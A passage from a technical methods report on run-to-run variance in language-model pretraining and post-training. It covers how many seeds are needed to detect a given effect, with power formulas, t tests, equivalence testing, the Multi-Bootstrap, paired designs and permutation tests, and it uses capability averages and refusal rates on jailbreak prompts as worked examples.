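Gao and colleagues tested a method that places each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training, then uses ordinary text for the last 10%. A 1.6B model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on the ten benchmarks, against 55.7% for a standard model. They trained one model per condition, using 1,536 GPU-hours for each. To see whether a one-point gain could be due to chance, they branched from the standard model's checkpoint at 90% of training, completing the last 10% three times on separate sets of documents.

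The three branches scored 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The standard deviation on individual benchmarks reached 0.9 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that the variance of their experiments should be low. Two additional branches took about 300 GPU-hours, a tenth of what two more full runs would take.

Branching several runs from one checkpoint at 90% of training estimates only the variance that the last 10% adds, so it cannot show how much full runs would vary. By the law of total variance, the variance of a full run's score is the average variance added by the last 10% plus the variance of the expected final score across different states at the 90% mark.

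That part is likely to be small. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), by Frankle and colleagues, introduced a general form of this experiment. They copied a network partway through training, trained the copies on different data orders, and measured the barrier between the results. Kwok and colleagues later did the same with small perturbations. According to *Model Merging* (2026), a survey, Frankle and colleagues found that standard vision models become stable early in training, and that copies made after that point end up in one region with no barrier between them. Gao and colleagues also used a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak. It was down to about 12% of the peak by the 90% mark, so the branches could move only a little apart.

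Given the standard deviations on the ten individual benchmarks, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points if they varied independently across the branches. The measured value is 0.1, so the branches show no sign that one was generally better than another. Full runs, such as those in PolyPythias, do differ in general quality. Branching therefore seems to capture chance changes in the answers to individual questions, which largely cancel in an average, but to miss differences in general quality, which do not cancel.

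For 1B models, the pooled standard deviation between full runs on a ten-benchmark average was 0.58 points, nearly six times the branch estimate of 0.1. The benchmarks and training budgets differ, and the branch estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only three branches (the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.63). Still, the result looks much stronger with the branch estimate, which makes a one-point gain equal to seven standard deviations of the difference between two runs. With 0.58, the same gain is 1.2 standard deviations, and two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least that much about 22% of the time.

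Gao and colleagues provide better evidence for the method by repeating the comparison in other settings. The gain was 0.2 points at 600M parameters and 0.6 points at both 3B and 8B. At 1.6B it was 1.1 points on C4, an older web corpus, and they also report a gain on a third corpus. Including the original comparison, the method did better in all six, which would happen one time in 64 if it made no difference.

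## How many runs are needed to detect a given effect

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the run-to-run standard deviation, so underestimating that deviation can leave an experiment with too few runs. To detect a half-point gain on a ten-benchmark average, a lab using the branch estimate of 0.1 points would train three models per arm. The standard deviation between full runs is about 0.6 points, which requires 24 models per arm.

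### The formula for two arms

Suppose a lab trains n runs of a baseline recipe and n runs of a modified one, then compares the two average scores. Let σ be the run-to-run standard deviation, assumed equal in both arms, and let δ be the true difference between the recipes' averages. Each arm's average has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between them has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard error of

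SE = σ√(2/n)

The lab calls the difference significant if it is larger than z_α standard errors. For a two-sided test with a 5% false positive rate, z_α is 1.96, because a value from a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the centre 5% of the time. If the effect is real, the measured differences scatter around δ instead of zero. For 80% of them to pass the threshold, δ must lie z_β = 0.84 standard errors above it. Therefore

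δ = (z_α + z_β) × σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ²

With these values, 2(z_α + z_β)² is 15.7, so a lab needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² runs per arm. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases z_β from 0.84 to 1.28 and the number of runs by about a third.

Chang and colleagues appear to provide the only measured σ for refusals that includes full pretraining runs. They estimate that a 1B assistant's average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.44 points (95% interval 2.96 to 3.88), combining variation from the base model and post-training. With this σ, the formula gives 2 runs per arm to detect an effect of 10 points, 8 for 5 points, 21 for 3 points and 47 for 2 points.

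Differences between ordinary web corpora are likely to be 2 to 5 points. The 25 recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so two recipes drawn at random would differ by about 4 points on average if the averages were normally distributed. Without the one heavily filtered recipe, that falls to about 2.4 points.

These are points on WildGuard's scale. Correcting for its over-counting shrinks σ and δ by the same factor, so the number of runs doesn't change as long as the lab measures both on the same scale. A 3-point drop in the corrected rate is about 5.7 points on WildGuard's scale, for which the formula gives 6 runs instead of 21.

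### When the same runs must also supply σ

The formula treats σ as known. A lab that estimates σ from the runs it is comparing needs a t test, which replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution: 4.30 with two runs per arm, 2.78 with three, 2.45 with four and 2.10 with ten.

The next table applies this correction at σ = 3.44. The last column gives the actual power of a t test when the number of runs comes from the uncorrected formula with a target power of 80%.

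| True effect (points) | Runs per arm, formula | Runs per arm, t test | Power of a t test with the formula's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 77% |
| 3 | 21 | 22 | 79% |
| 2 | 47 | 48 | 80% |

With two runs per arm, the standard error equals σ, so the gap must exceed 4.30 times the estimated standard deviation. If that estimate is exact, the threshold is 14.8 points, and a true effect of 10 points will usually produce a smaller gap. With 21 runs per arm, the multiplier is 2.02 and the correction adds only one run, and it adds about one run whenever the formula gives more than about five. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) advises reading any answer below five as "at least five".

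The capability average is much less noisy. With σ at 0.6 points, the t test needs 3 runs per arm to detect a difference of 2 points, 7 for 1 point, 24 for half a point and 64 for 0.3 points. The uncorrected formula gives 2, 6, 23 and 63. Differences between data mixes are often well under 2 points, so the lower noise does not necessarily reduce the number of runs these experiments need.

*ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning web text, used about the right number of runs to compare its corpus with a rival, UltraX. It pretrained a 400M model five times on each corpus. The mean scores on Core, a benchmark measure, were 0.154 for ReScraper and 0.142 for UltraX, with standard deviations of 0.0039 and 0.0036. The gap is 3.3 standard deviations, and the worst ReScraper run beat the best UltraX run. If these were the true means and standard deviations, three runs per corpus would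 have been enough to detect the difference. The paper repeated runs only at this size, its smallest, so the noise in its single runs of larger models is unknown.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) compares two variants of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The difference was not significant with five seeds per variant. With ten, the average scores were 3,690 and 5,323, a gap of 1.27 standard deviations (p = 0.0037). For a true gap of that size, a t test has about 42% power with five runs per variant and 77% with ten, so five runs would miss it more often than not.

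A lab should choose the number of runs in advance. If it tests after five runs per arm, trains five more per arm when the result isn't significant, and then tests again at the same threshold, its false positive rate rises from 5% to about 8%.

### How well a few runs measure σ

The plan also requires a value for σ before any runs exist. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating the standard deviation from a pilot of about ten seeds, then calculating how many are needed. For a 1B language model, that pilot would use more compute than many complete studies. Smaller pilots give poor estimates, as the next table shows for normally distributed scores.

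| Runs used to estimate σ | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of the estimate | Resulting range for the number of runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 40 times |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 times |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 times |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.58 to 2.1 times |
| 3 for each of 25 recipes | 0.84 to 1.2 | 0.70 to 1.5 times |

The last column is the square of the middle one because n is proportional to σ². Three baseline seeds in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points on a set of downstream tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With that value, the uncorrected formula gives 4 runs per arm to detect a half-point difference. But the true σ could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.13 and 1.6, which would require anywhere from 2 to about 160 runs per arm.

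When a collection repeats many recipes a few times each, pooling the variance across recipes takes the least compute to estimate σ precisely. Chang and colleagues got their capability σ of 0.58 points this way. Each recipe's three runs contribute two degrees of freedom, the number of independent deviations left after computing the recipe's average. The 25 recipes together give 50 degrees of freedom, as many as 51 runs of one recipe would.

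If a lab assumes that its own recipes are about as noisy as the pooled ones, it can use the pooled σ both to plan the experiment and to test the result. With 50 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.01, close to the 1.96 in the formula. Two runs per arm would then detect a 10-point effect on refusals about 81% of the time, compared with 37% if σ had to be estimated from those four runs.

Small pilots also exaggerate the effect relative to the noise. Researchers often describe an effect by Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. When a few runs happen to lie close together, the divisor is too small and d becomes very large, so d is too high on average. Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *NLPStatTest*, a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, include the standard correction, Hedges' g:

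g = d × (1 − 3/(4n − 9))

They define n as the number of paired differences, but this formula is for two separate groups, where n is the total number of runs. For two arms of three runs, n is 6 and the correction factor is 0.8. A lab that put the uncorrected d from a pilot of this size into the sample-size formula would plan about two-thirds of the runs it needs, even before accounting for the error in d.

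Card and colleagues recommend calculating statistical power for a range of plausible values instead of a single guess. Over Chang and colleagues' interval for the refusal σ, the t test needs between 17 and 28 runs per arm to detect a 3-point effect. That range is narrow enough to plan with, but even its lower end takes a lot of compute. At 22 runs per arm, training, post-training and testing 44 1B models would take about 34,000 H200 GPU-hours, three times the computing budget of the study that measured σ.

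### Showing that a change makes no difference

A non-significant difference is weak evidence for a claim of no effect, such as a lab's claim that filtering its data leaves capability unharmed. With σ at 0.6 and three runs per arm, a t test misses a true loss of one point about two-thirds of the time.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* uses TOST (two one-sided tests). The experimenter first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter. The experimenter calls the methods equivalent only if one test rejects the hypothesis that the new method is worse by δ or more and the other rejects the hypothesis that it is better by δ or more. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0136, a margin of 0.01 requires 33 runs per method for 80% power, and a margin of 0.0173 requires 12.

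The paper checks the procedure on 1,000 runs of one configuration. It repeatedly draws two non-overlapping groups of runs, applies the test, and counts the results. Among the cases where the true difference was exactly at the margin, the highest false positive rate was 5.5%, against an intended 5%. Chance would produce about that much excess over that many cases.

When the true difference is zero, showing equivalence within δ takes slightly more runs than detecting an effect of size δ, because the constant in the formula is 17.1 instead of 15.7. A lab would need about 26 runs per arm to show that two recipes agree within half a point on the capability average, and about 24 to show that they agree within 3 points on refusals.

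### Base models and post-training seeds

Post-training is much cheaper than pretraining, which makes it tempting to build many assistants from few base models. If a lab trains n_B base models and post-trains each one n_P times with different seeds, the variance of the recipe's average score is

σ_B²/n_B + σ_P²/(n_B × n_P)

Here σ_B² and σ_P² are the components B and P from the earlier formula. For the non-refusal rate, σ_B is 2.7 points and σ_P is 2.1 points. All assistants built on one base model share that model's difference from the recipe's average, so averaging over them cannot remove it. Adding post-training seeds reduces only the second term.

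Chang and colleagues calculated the standard error of a recipe's average for each design they had measured:

| Base models | 1 post-training seed each | 2 seeds each | 4 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Two base models with one assistant each give a smaller standard error than one base model with four assistants, though the intervals for these two measured designs overlap. The standard error is also smaller than the 2.7 points that would remain for one base model with unlimited post-training seeds. None of these designs reaches a standard error of one point. By the same formula, 12 base models with one seed each would reach it, since (7.3 + 4.4)/12 is just under 1. At least eight base models are needed however many post-training seeds are used, because with seven the base-model term alone is 7.3/7, which is more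 than 1. On harmless prompts, where base models differ more, the smallest design that reaches one point is 19 base models with two seeds each.

A lab cannot reliably detect a one-point effect when the mean of each arm has a standard error of one point. With 12 runs in each arm, the difference between the arms then has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the t test reaches 80% power only for effects of about 4 points. With three runs in each arm, the standard error of each mean is 2 points, and the test reaches 80% power only for effects of more than 10 points.

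Extra post-training seeds can still be good value. If a base model costs c_B and each assistant built from it costs c_P, the cheapest design for a given standard error has about

n_P = (σ_P/σ_B) × √(c_B/c_P)

With Chang and colleagues' 745 GPU-hours for a 1B pretraining run and about 32 for one assistant, including generating and judging its answers, the formula gives 3.8, so training three or four assistants with different seeds per base model is about right. Twelve base models with one assistant each would use about 9,300 GPU-hours, while nine with three each would reach the same standard error with about 7,600. For a 3-point effect, training four assistants per base model instead of one reduces the number of base models needed per arm from 22 to about 16. Training unlimited assistants would reduce it only to about 14.

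The analysis also has to account for which assistants share a base model. Three base models with four assistants each give twelve scores. Treating these as independent gives a standard error of 3.44/√12, or 1.0 points, but the correct figure is 1.7. The simplest remedy is to average the scores of the assistants from each base model and run the t test on the three averages, with n = 3.

### Unequal arms

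Many labs already have several runs of their standard recipe and can afford one run of a modified version. For arms with n₁ and n₂ runs, the standard error of the difference is σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). With one modified run and k baseline runs, it becomes

σ√(1 + 1/k)

When a single modified run is compared with the mean of n baseline runs, the standard deviation of the difference is σ multiplied by √(1 + 1/n). This factor is 1.41 for one baseline run, 1.15 for three and 1.05 for ten, and it never falls below 1. If the lab knows σ to be 3.44 points, the smallest effect detectable with 80% power is 13.6 points with one baseline run, 11.1 with three and 9.6 with an unlimited number. With three or more baseline runs, most of the uncertainty comes from the single modified run.

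Additional baseline runs help more if the lab has to estimate σ from them. With three baseline runs, the gap must exceed about five estimated standard deviations to be significant, because the multiplier of 4.30 is multiplied by the factor of 1.15. With ten, the gap must exceed only 2.4 estimated standard deviations.

Chang and colleagues applied this formula when they checked that their reruns of a DataDecide model were normal members of its recipe. For each rerun they computed

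z = |x − m̄| / (σ√(4/3))

where x is the rerun's score, m̄ is the average of the three released runs, and 4/3 is 1 + 1/k for k = 3. They accepted any rerun with a z of at most 2. One scored 56.82% on the ten-benchmark average, compared with 57.89% for the released runs. The gap of 1.07 points divided by 0.67 gives 1.60, the largest value among the four reruns. Passing this check does not establish that a rerun is identical in distribution to the originals. If the new training set-up had lowered the true average by a full point, a single rerun would still have passed about 70% of the time.

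For a fixed total number of runs, splitting them equally between two recipes gives the smallest standard error for the difference. With twelve runs, a six-six split gives 0.58σ and a two-ten split gives 0.77σ. When a study compares m modified recipes with one shared baseline, however, the baseline should have about √m times as many runs as each modified recipe, so nine recipes with two runs each call for six baseline runs. The comparisons share the baseline's error, so a baseline that happens to score too high makes all nine modifications look worse.

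### Repeated evaluations are a different experiment

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, derive the same two-arm formula for AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. They tested three models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The standard deviation of the success rate between repeats ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, they calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

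The figures assume a known σ. A t test would need 10 runs instead of 9, and the smallest figures are much too optimistic. They list a single run as sufficient to detect a 10-point improvement at 5% significance at all three noise levels, but a t test can't be computed from one run per arm.

These repetitions rerun the same trained model, so the σ of 1.5 excludes variance from pretraining and post-training. Nine evaluations of each agent therefore compare two trained models rather than the recipes used to train them. Each of the team's locally hosted evaluation runs took about 44 A100 GPU-hours, a small fraction of the compute for one 1B pretraining run.

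The agent results support the assumption of a normal distribution. Scores in 11 of the 12 groups passed a standard normality test, and one failure in twelve is unsurprising at the 5% level. Bjarnason and colleagues caution, however, that with ten runs the test would miss moderate departures from normality. The assumption is less safe for pretraining, given the two outliers among the 50 PolyPythias runs. A lab that expects an occasional bad run can estimate its power with the simulation method of Card and colleagues, drawing a few of the simulated runs from a much wider distribution.

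### Runs per arm for common cases

The table gives the number of runs per arm needed for 80% power in a two-sided t test at 5% significance, where the lab estimates σ from the same runs. Entries above 100 are rounded to the nearest ten. For refusals, one run means one base model with one post-training seed.

| σ (points) | Where a σ of about this size occurs | 0.5-point effect | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
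|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Average of ten capability benchmarks, 1B | 24 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | A typical single benchmark, 1B | 64 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | The noisiest single benchmarks, 1B | 250 | 64 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 3.44 | Non-refusal rate on jailbreaks, 1B | 740 | 190 | 48 | 22 | 9 | 4 |
| 4.51 | Non-refusal rate on harmless prompts, 1B | 1,280 | 320 | 81 | 37 | 14 | 5 |

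Only the ratio of δ to σ matters, so the row for σ = 1 also works for other values of σ. For example, detecting a 6-point effect when σ = 3 takes 6 runs, the entry for 2 points. These numbers are for independent arms, and pairing runs can reduce the number needed if the paired scores are strongly correlated.

These run counts also assume a single planned comparison. If a lab tests ten independent measures at the 5% level and none has really changed, it will find at least one significant difference 40% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% for each measure keeps the overall false positive rate at about 5%, but raises the number of runs needed by about 70%.

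## Testing an intervention with several seeds and with paired checkpoints

Training several runs per arm produces a grid of results, with a row for each test item and a column for each run. A t test on the runs' scores accounts for variation between runs but treats the items as fixed, and a bootstrap over items does the reverse. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues published along with their 25 BERT runs, accounts for both sources of variation.

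### The Multi-Bootstrap

A bootstrap draws with replacement, meaning that each pick goes back into the pool, so five draws from five runs might give run 2 twice and run 4 not at all. The Multi-Bootstrap redraws runs and test items separately, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    items = pick N of the N test items, with replacement
    runs  = pick n of the n runs, with replacement
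    for each picked run:
        compute its score on the picked items
    save the average of these scores
95% interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved averages
```

Each repetition uses the same redrawn items for all runs, so drawing an item that is hard for every run lowers all their scores together. If the lab fine-tuned each checkpoint several times, each repetition averages over those fine-tuning runs instead of redrawing them.

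To compare two arms, the method saves the differences between their scores. The p-value is the share of these differences that have the wrong sign, for example because the modified recipe did worse. This is a one-sided test, so its p-values are about half those of the two-sided tests in the previous section.

How the method draws runs depends on the experiment's design. In a fixed-baseline design, the lab compares its runs with a single score, such as human performance or the score of a published checkpoint. It redraws its own runs and checks where the baseline falls in the distribution. Sellam and colleagues used this design to compare their procedure with Google's original BERT on SQuAD 2.0, where their runs scored 1.9 to 2.9 points higher (95% interval). Because the baseline was a single checkpoint, this result doesn't show how their procedure compares with Google's.

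In a paired design, each model in one arm has a partner in the other arm that started from the same checkpoint. In each repetition, the method draws one set of checkpoints and uses it for both arms. In an unpaired design, the arms have separate runs, so the method draws a set of runs for each arm but still uses the same items for both.

### Gender-swapped text

Sellam and colleagues demonstrated the method on an intervention against gender bias. They randomly swapped gendered pronouns in training text, which should weaken a model's association between, say, "doctor" and "he". They measured the effect with the Winogender bias correlation, which had ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across their 25 runs.

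They first applied the intervention by pretraining each of the 25 checkpoints for another 50,000 steps on the swapped text. This took 1.25 million steps in total, fewer than the two million needed for one new run. They then trained 25 new models on the swapped text from the start. They scored every model as before, averaging over five pronoun classifiers.

| Comparison | What the bootstrap redraws | Bias correlation | Difference | p-value |
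|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoints, then continued training | Checkpoints and occupations (paired) | 0.423 to 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |
| Continued training, then training from scratch | Runs and occupations (unpaired) | 0.256 to 0.192 | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Same comparison | Runs only | 0.264 to 0.194 | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Same comparison | Occupations only | 0.259 to 0.193 | −0.067 | 0.053 |

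The averages for the same models differ slightly between rows, probably because each row uses its own 1,000 random redraws. Accuracy hardly changed in either comparison.

Continued training clearly lowered the bias correlation. The scores overlap (0.1 to 0.7 before, 0.0 to 0.4 after), but the team could compare each checkpoint with its own continuation, and most improved. However, the original checkpoints received no extra training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the swapped text from the effect of 50,000 more steps. Continuing a second copy of each checkpoint on ordinary text would have separated the two.

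Training from scratch gave a still lower bias correlation, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. Redrawing only the runs gives p = 0.005, but this tests only whether new runs would show the same difference on these 60 occupations. Redrawing only the occupations tests whether these particular models would differ on other occupations. A claim about gender bias in general has to hold for both new runs and new occupations, and redrawing both gives p = 0.132. Most of the uncertainty seems to come from the occupations, so a test with more occupations would help more than additional runs. The from-scratch models also differed from the original checkpoints in more than the swapped text, since they predicted only 20 hidden tokens per sequence instead of 80.

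The team also compared two of their original runs after training 25 pronoun classifiers on each. Seed 0 had a bias correlation of 0.368 and seed 1 had 0.571, a difference of 0.203 (p = 0.009). This difference is larger than the average effect of the swapped text, even though both models came from the same recipe.

### Why pairing helps

Let X be the score of a model from the baseline arm and Y the score of its partner from the modified arm. The variance of their difference is

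Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

If both arms have the same standard deviation σ and the correlation between partners is ρ, the covariance is ρσ², which gives the formula used earlier for arms that share a seed:

Var(X − Y) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With n pairs, the variance of the average difference is this amount divided by n. At ρ = 0 it equals the variance for independent arms. At ρ = 0.5 it is half as large, the same reduction the lab would get from twice as many independent runs.

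Suppose the five invented misalignment scores from the start, 46, 38, 36, 38 and 42, belong to five checkpoints that the lab continued training on ordinary text, and that it also trained a copy of each checkpoint on stories about trustworthy machines.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued on ordinary text | 46 | 38 | 36 | 38 | 42 | 40 | 16 |
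| Continued on the new stories | 41 | 34 | 33 | 32 | 35 | 35 | 12.5 |
| Difference | −5 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −7 | −5 | 2.5 |

An unpaired analysis adds the variances of the two arms. The standard error of the difference is √((16 + 12.5)/5), or 2.4 points, so the five-point gap is 2.1 standard errors. This is below the t test's significance threshold of 2.31 (p = 0.07). A paired analysis uses only the bottom row. Its standard error is √(2.5/5), or 0.71 points, so the same gap is 7.1 standard errors (p = 0.002). The partners' scores have a correlation of 0.92, so most of the variation between checkpoints cancels in the differences.

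Pairing halves the degrees of freedom, from 2(n − 1) for two independent arms of n runs to n − 1 for n pairs, which makes the t multiplier larger. With five pairs, the smaller variance makes up for this if the within-pair correlation ρ is above about 0.31. With three pairs ρ has to exceed 0.58, and with two pairs 0.89.

The correlation ρ depends on how much of their variation the partners inherit from their shared checkpoint. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* reanalyses the BERT runs and finds that two fine-tunings of one checkpoint have a correlation of 0.38 on two language-understanding tasks and 0.13 on a third, where fine-tuning is unstable. These values are too low for pairing to help with only three pairs of single fine-tunings. Averaging five fine-tunings per checkpoint in each arm would raise the 0.38 to about 0.75, because averaging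 shrinks only the variance that the partners don't share.

The outlook is better for refusals. The variance components that Chang and colleagues measured (7.3 for the base model and 4.4 for the post-training seed) imply a ρ of 7.3/11.7, or 0.62, between two assistants built on one base model. To detect a 3-point effect of a change in post-training, a lab would then need about 10 base models, each post-trained both ways, compared with 44 if the arms were independent. This assumes that the change shifts every base model by the same amount. If some respond more than others, ρ will be lower and the lab will need more pairs.

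A paired experiment needs several checkpoints. A lab that branches ten pairs from a single checkpoint can estimate the intervention's effect on that checkpoint precisely, but it cannot measure how the effect varies across checkpoints.

Paired runs also have to share part of their training. Two runs that share only a seed number diverge early, so they don't count as pairs here. *Equivalence testing and run-count design* includes two comparisons of small image classifiers, each with ten same-seed pairs, and the correlations within pairs were −0.23 and −0.44. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish either value from zero. If these correlations were accurate, a matched design would need 36 and 28 runs in total, respectively, compared with 28 and 20 for independent arms.

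### Data present from the first step

Branching can test only how new text affects a model already trained on everything before the branch. Branching late can't show whether leaving out stories about treacherous machines makes models safer, because the checkpoints have already been trained on those stories. Removing the stories from the rest of training is a different intervention from never including them, and its effect could be smaller or larger.

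In the gender-swap study, continued training lowered the bias correlation by about 0.16 relative to the original checkpoints, and training from scratch lowered it by about 0.23. If both figures are right, late exposure achieved roughly 70% of the full effect. However, the difference between them has p = 0.132, so late exposure may have achieved all of it.

Branching earlier would bring the test closer to the real question, since the arms would differ for more of their training, but it would also weaken the pairing. Even reruns from one seed diverge, so partners that separate near the beginning would probably end with a ρ close to zero. Each pair would then require two full runs, and the paired test would have fewer degrees of freedom than an unpaired one. A claim about data present from the first step therefore needs independent runs in each arm and an unpaired test.

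### Two web corpora with five seeds each

*ReScraper* provides such a test in its comparison with UltraX, which used five 400M runs on each corpus. Welch's t test, the version that does not assume equal variances in the two arms, needs only the means (0.15392 and 0.14162) and the standard deviations (0.00387 and 0.00356). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.00387²/5 + 0.00356²/5) = 0.00235

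The gap of 0.0123 is 5.2 times as large. Welch's formula for the degrees of freedom is

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / (s₁⁴/(n₁²(n₁ − 1)) + s₂⁴/(n₂²(n₂ − 1)))

which gives 7.9 here, almost the maximum of 8, because the two arms are about equally noisy. If one arm had all the noise, ν would fall to 4. The result is a p-value below 0.001 and a 95% interval for the true gap of about 0.007 to 0.018. The interval covers variation between runs on these 22 benchmark tasks, not variation in the choice of tasks.

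The main results table in *ReScraper* reports one run of each recipe, with scores of 0.15345 and 0.13946. The gap between these scores is 14% larger than the gap between the five-run averages, so the published comparison slightly favored ReScraper by chance, but its conclusion holds.

That conclusion covers only UltraX. The strongest competitor at this size was a corpus cleaned with the rules of FineWeb, a public web dataset, which scored 0.14654 in a single run. Assuming the same noise, the standard error of the difference between the mean of the five ReScraper runs and that single run is 0.0037 × √(1/5 + 1), or 0.0041. The gap of 0.0074 is 1.8 standard errors, below the 2.3 required for significance. Five runs on the FineWeb corpus would settle whether ReScraper beats the best of the older methods at 400M.

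### Three to five seeds

The Multi-Bootstrap has a theoretical guarantee only for large numbers of runs and items. Its approximation is good with 25 runs but can fail badly with three to five, which is what most labs can afford.

Suppose a lab has three pairs and redraws the three differences with replacement. One of the 27 equally likely redraws picks the smallest difference three times. Its probability is 3.7%, which is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile is the smallest difference. Likewise, the upper end of the interval is the largest difference. The interval therefore excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign. If the intervention does nothing, that happens one time in four, so a test with a nominal 5% false positive rate has a real rate of 25%.

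With five pairs, the rate is still roughly one in six if the differences are normally distributed. A bootstrap estimate of the variance of a mean is, on average, (n − 1)/n times the true value, which makes it 20% too low with five runs and 50% too low with two. The bootstrap percentiles also don't allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread, as the multiplier in a t interval does.

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a protocol that applies bootstrap methods, including one that corrects for bias and skew, to about three per-seed differences. The correction changes which percentiles of the resampled averages are used, but no resampled average can lie outside the range of the observed differences. A bootstrap interval from three differences therefore contains the true effect at most about 75% of the time, unless the distribution of the differences is asymmetric.

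Simulations in *Equivalence testing and run-count design* agree. With two independent runs per arm and large variation between runs, the 95% interval from a bootstrap over both runs and items contained the true difference 83.5% of the time. When the runs agreed more closely on individual items, this coverage fell to 72.5%, and it was still only 89.7% with five runs. In the standard setting, coverage recovered to 94% or 95% between five and eight runs. Resampling only items gave coverage of about 53% regardless of the number of runs.

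The method can also be too conservative. If runs differ mainly in which items they get right, resampling both runs and items counts this variation up to three times. In some simulated settings, the intervals contained the true value 98% to 100% of the time. This overcounting may have made the gender-swap result somewhat too conservative. If the bootstrap distributions are bell-shaped, the p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027 when resampling only runs, 0.041 when resampling only occupations and 0.057 when resampling both. The first two combine to only 0.050.

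Reinforcement-learning researchers differ on the minimum number of seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) drew small sets from a pool of 200 runs and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs but good with about ten or more. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in the field, recommends at least 100 seeds for each pair of algorithm and environment. Its tests compared rankings over whole sets of environments, which is harder than comparing two averages.

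A t interval is the simplest alternative. *Equivalence testing and run-count design* recommends Welch's interval for three or fewer runs per arm. This interval held its nominal rate in simulations with equal variances. It is wide with two runs per arm because two runs provide little information about the spread between runs.

The pooled standard deviation from the previous section gives a narrower interval. For the ten-benchmark average with three runs per arm, the gap has to exceed about 1.3 points for the interval to exclude zero if the lab estimates the standard deviation of 0.58 from those six runs, but only 0.95 points if it uses the pooled value. A paired design requires the standard deviation of the differences, which the lab can pool over several interventions on the same kind of checkpoint.

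Permutation tests need neither a bell curve nor an estimate of σ. If the intervention does nothing, the labels on the runs are arbitrary, so the lab computes the difference for every possible way of assigning the ten scores to two groups of five and counts how many are at least as large as the real one. For pairs, it flips the sign of each difference in every possible combination. The number of combinations limits how small the p-value can get:

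| Runs per arm | t multiplier, independent arms | Smallest p-value, independent arms | t multiplier, pairs | Smallest p-value, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 0.33 | 12.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 0.10 | 4.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 0.029 | 3.18 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0.008 | 2.78 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 2.23 | 0.002 | 2.57 | 0.031 |

The p-values are two-sided. With three independent runs per arm, a permutation test can't reach significance at 5%, however large the effect. A paired design needs at least six pairs. The invented lab's five differences were all negative, and the paired t test gave p = 0.002, but a permutation test on five pairs can't go below 0.063. The t test gives a smaller p-value because it assumes the differences are normally distributed, which five differences can't confirm. For *ReScraper*, where every run beat every UltraX run, the permutation test gives 2/252, or 0.008,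 so the result does not depend on that assumption.

This limit is also a useful check on bootstrap p-values. Sellam and colleagues compared BERT after one and two million steps on five runs, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave p < 0.001 for an improvement of 0.7 points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another. If all five runs improve, resampling them can never produce a negative average, so a tiny p-value mostly reflects that the runs agreed. The conclusion still holds here, as the reanalysis in *Equivalence testing and run-count design*, which uses slightly different fine-tuning, gives an improvement of 0.94 points with a 90% t interval of 0.73 to 1.14.

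Even a valid test produces false positives at its stated rate. *How Many Random Seeds?* compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms with five seeds each. Welch's test gave p = 0.031 and the bootstrap interval also excluded zero, even though the two algorithms perform the same.

No test can account for a kind of run that is missing from the sample, such as the two PolyPythias outliers. When such a run appears, readers can recognize it only from the individual scores. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), an image-recognition study with four seeds per setting, reports all four scores with its bootstrap intervals so that readers can see whether all the runs shifted similarly or one run moved the average. It treats the intervals as descriptions of those four runs, not as significance tests.

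## How often conclusions from single runs fail to hold

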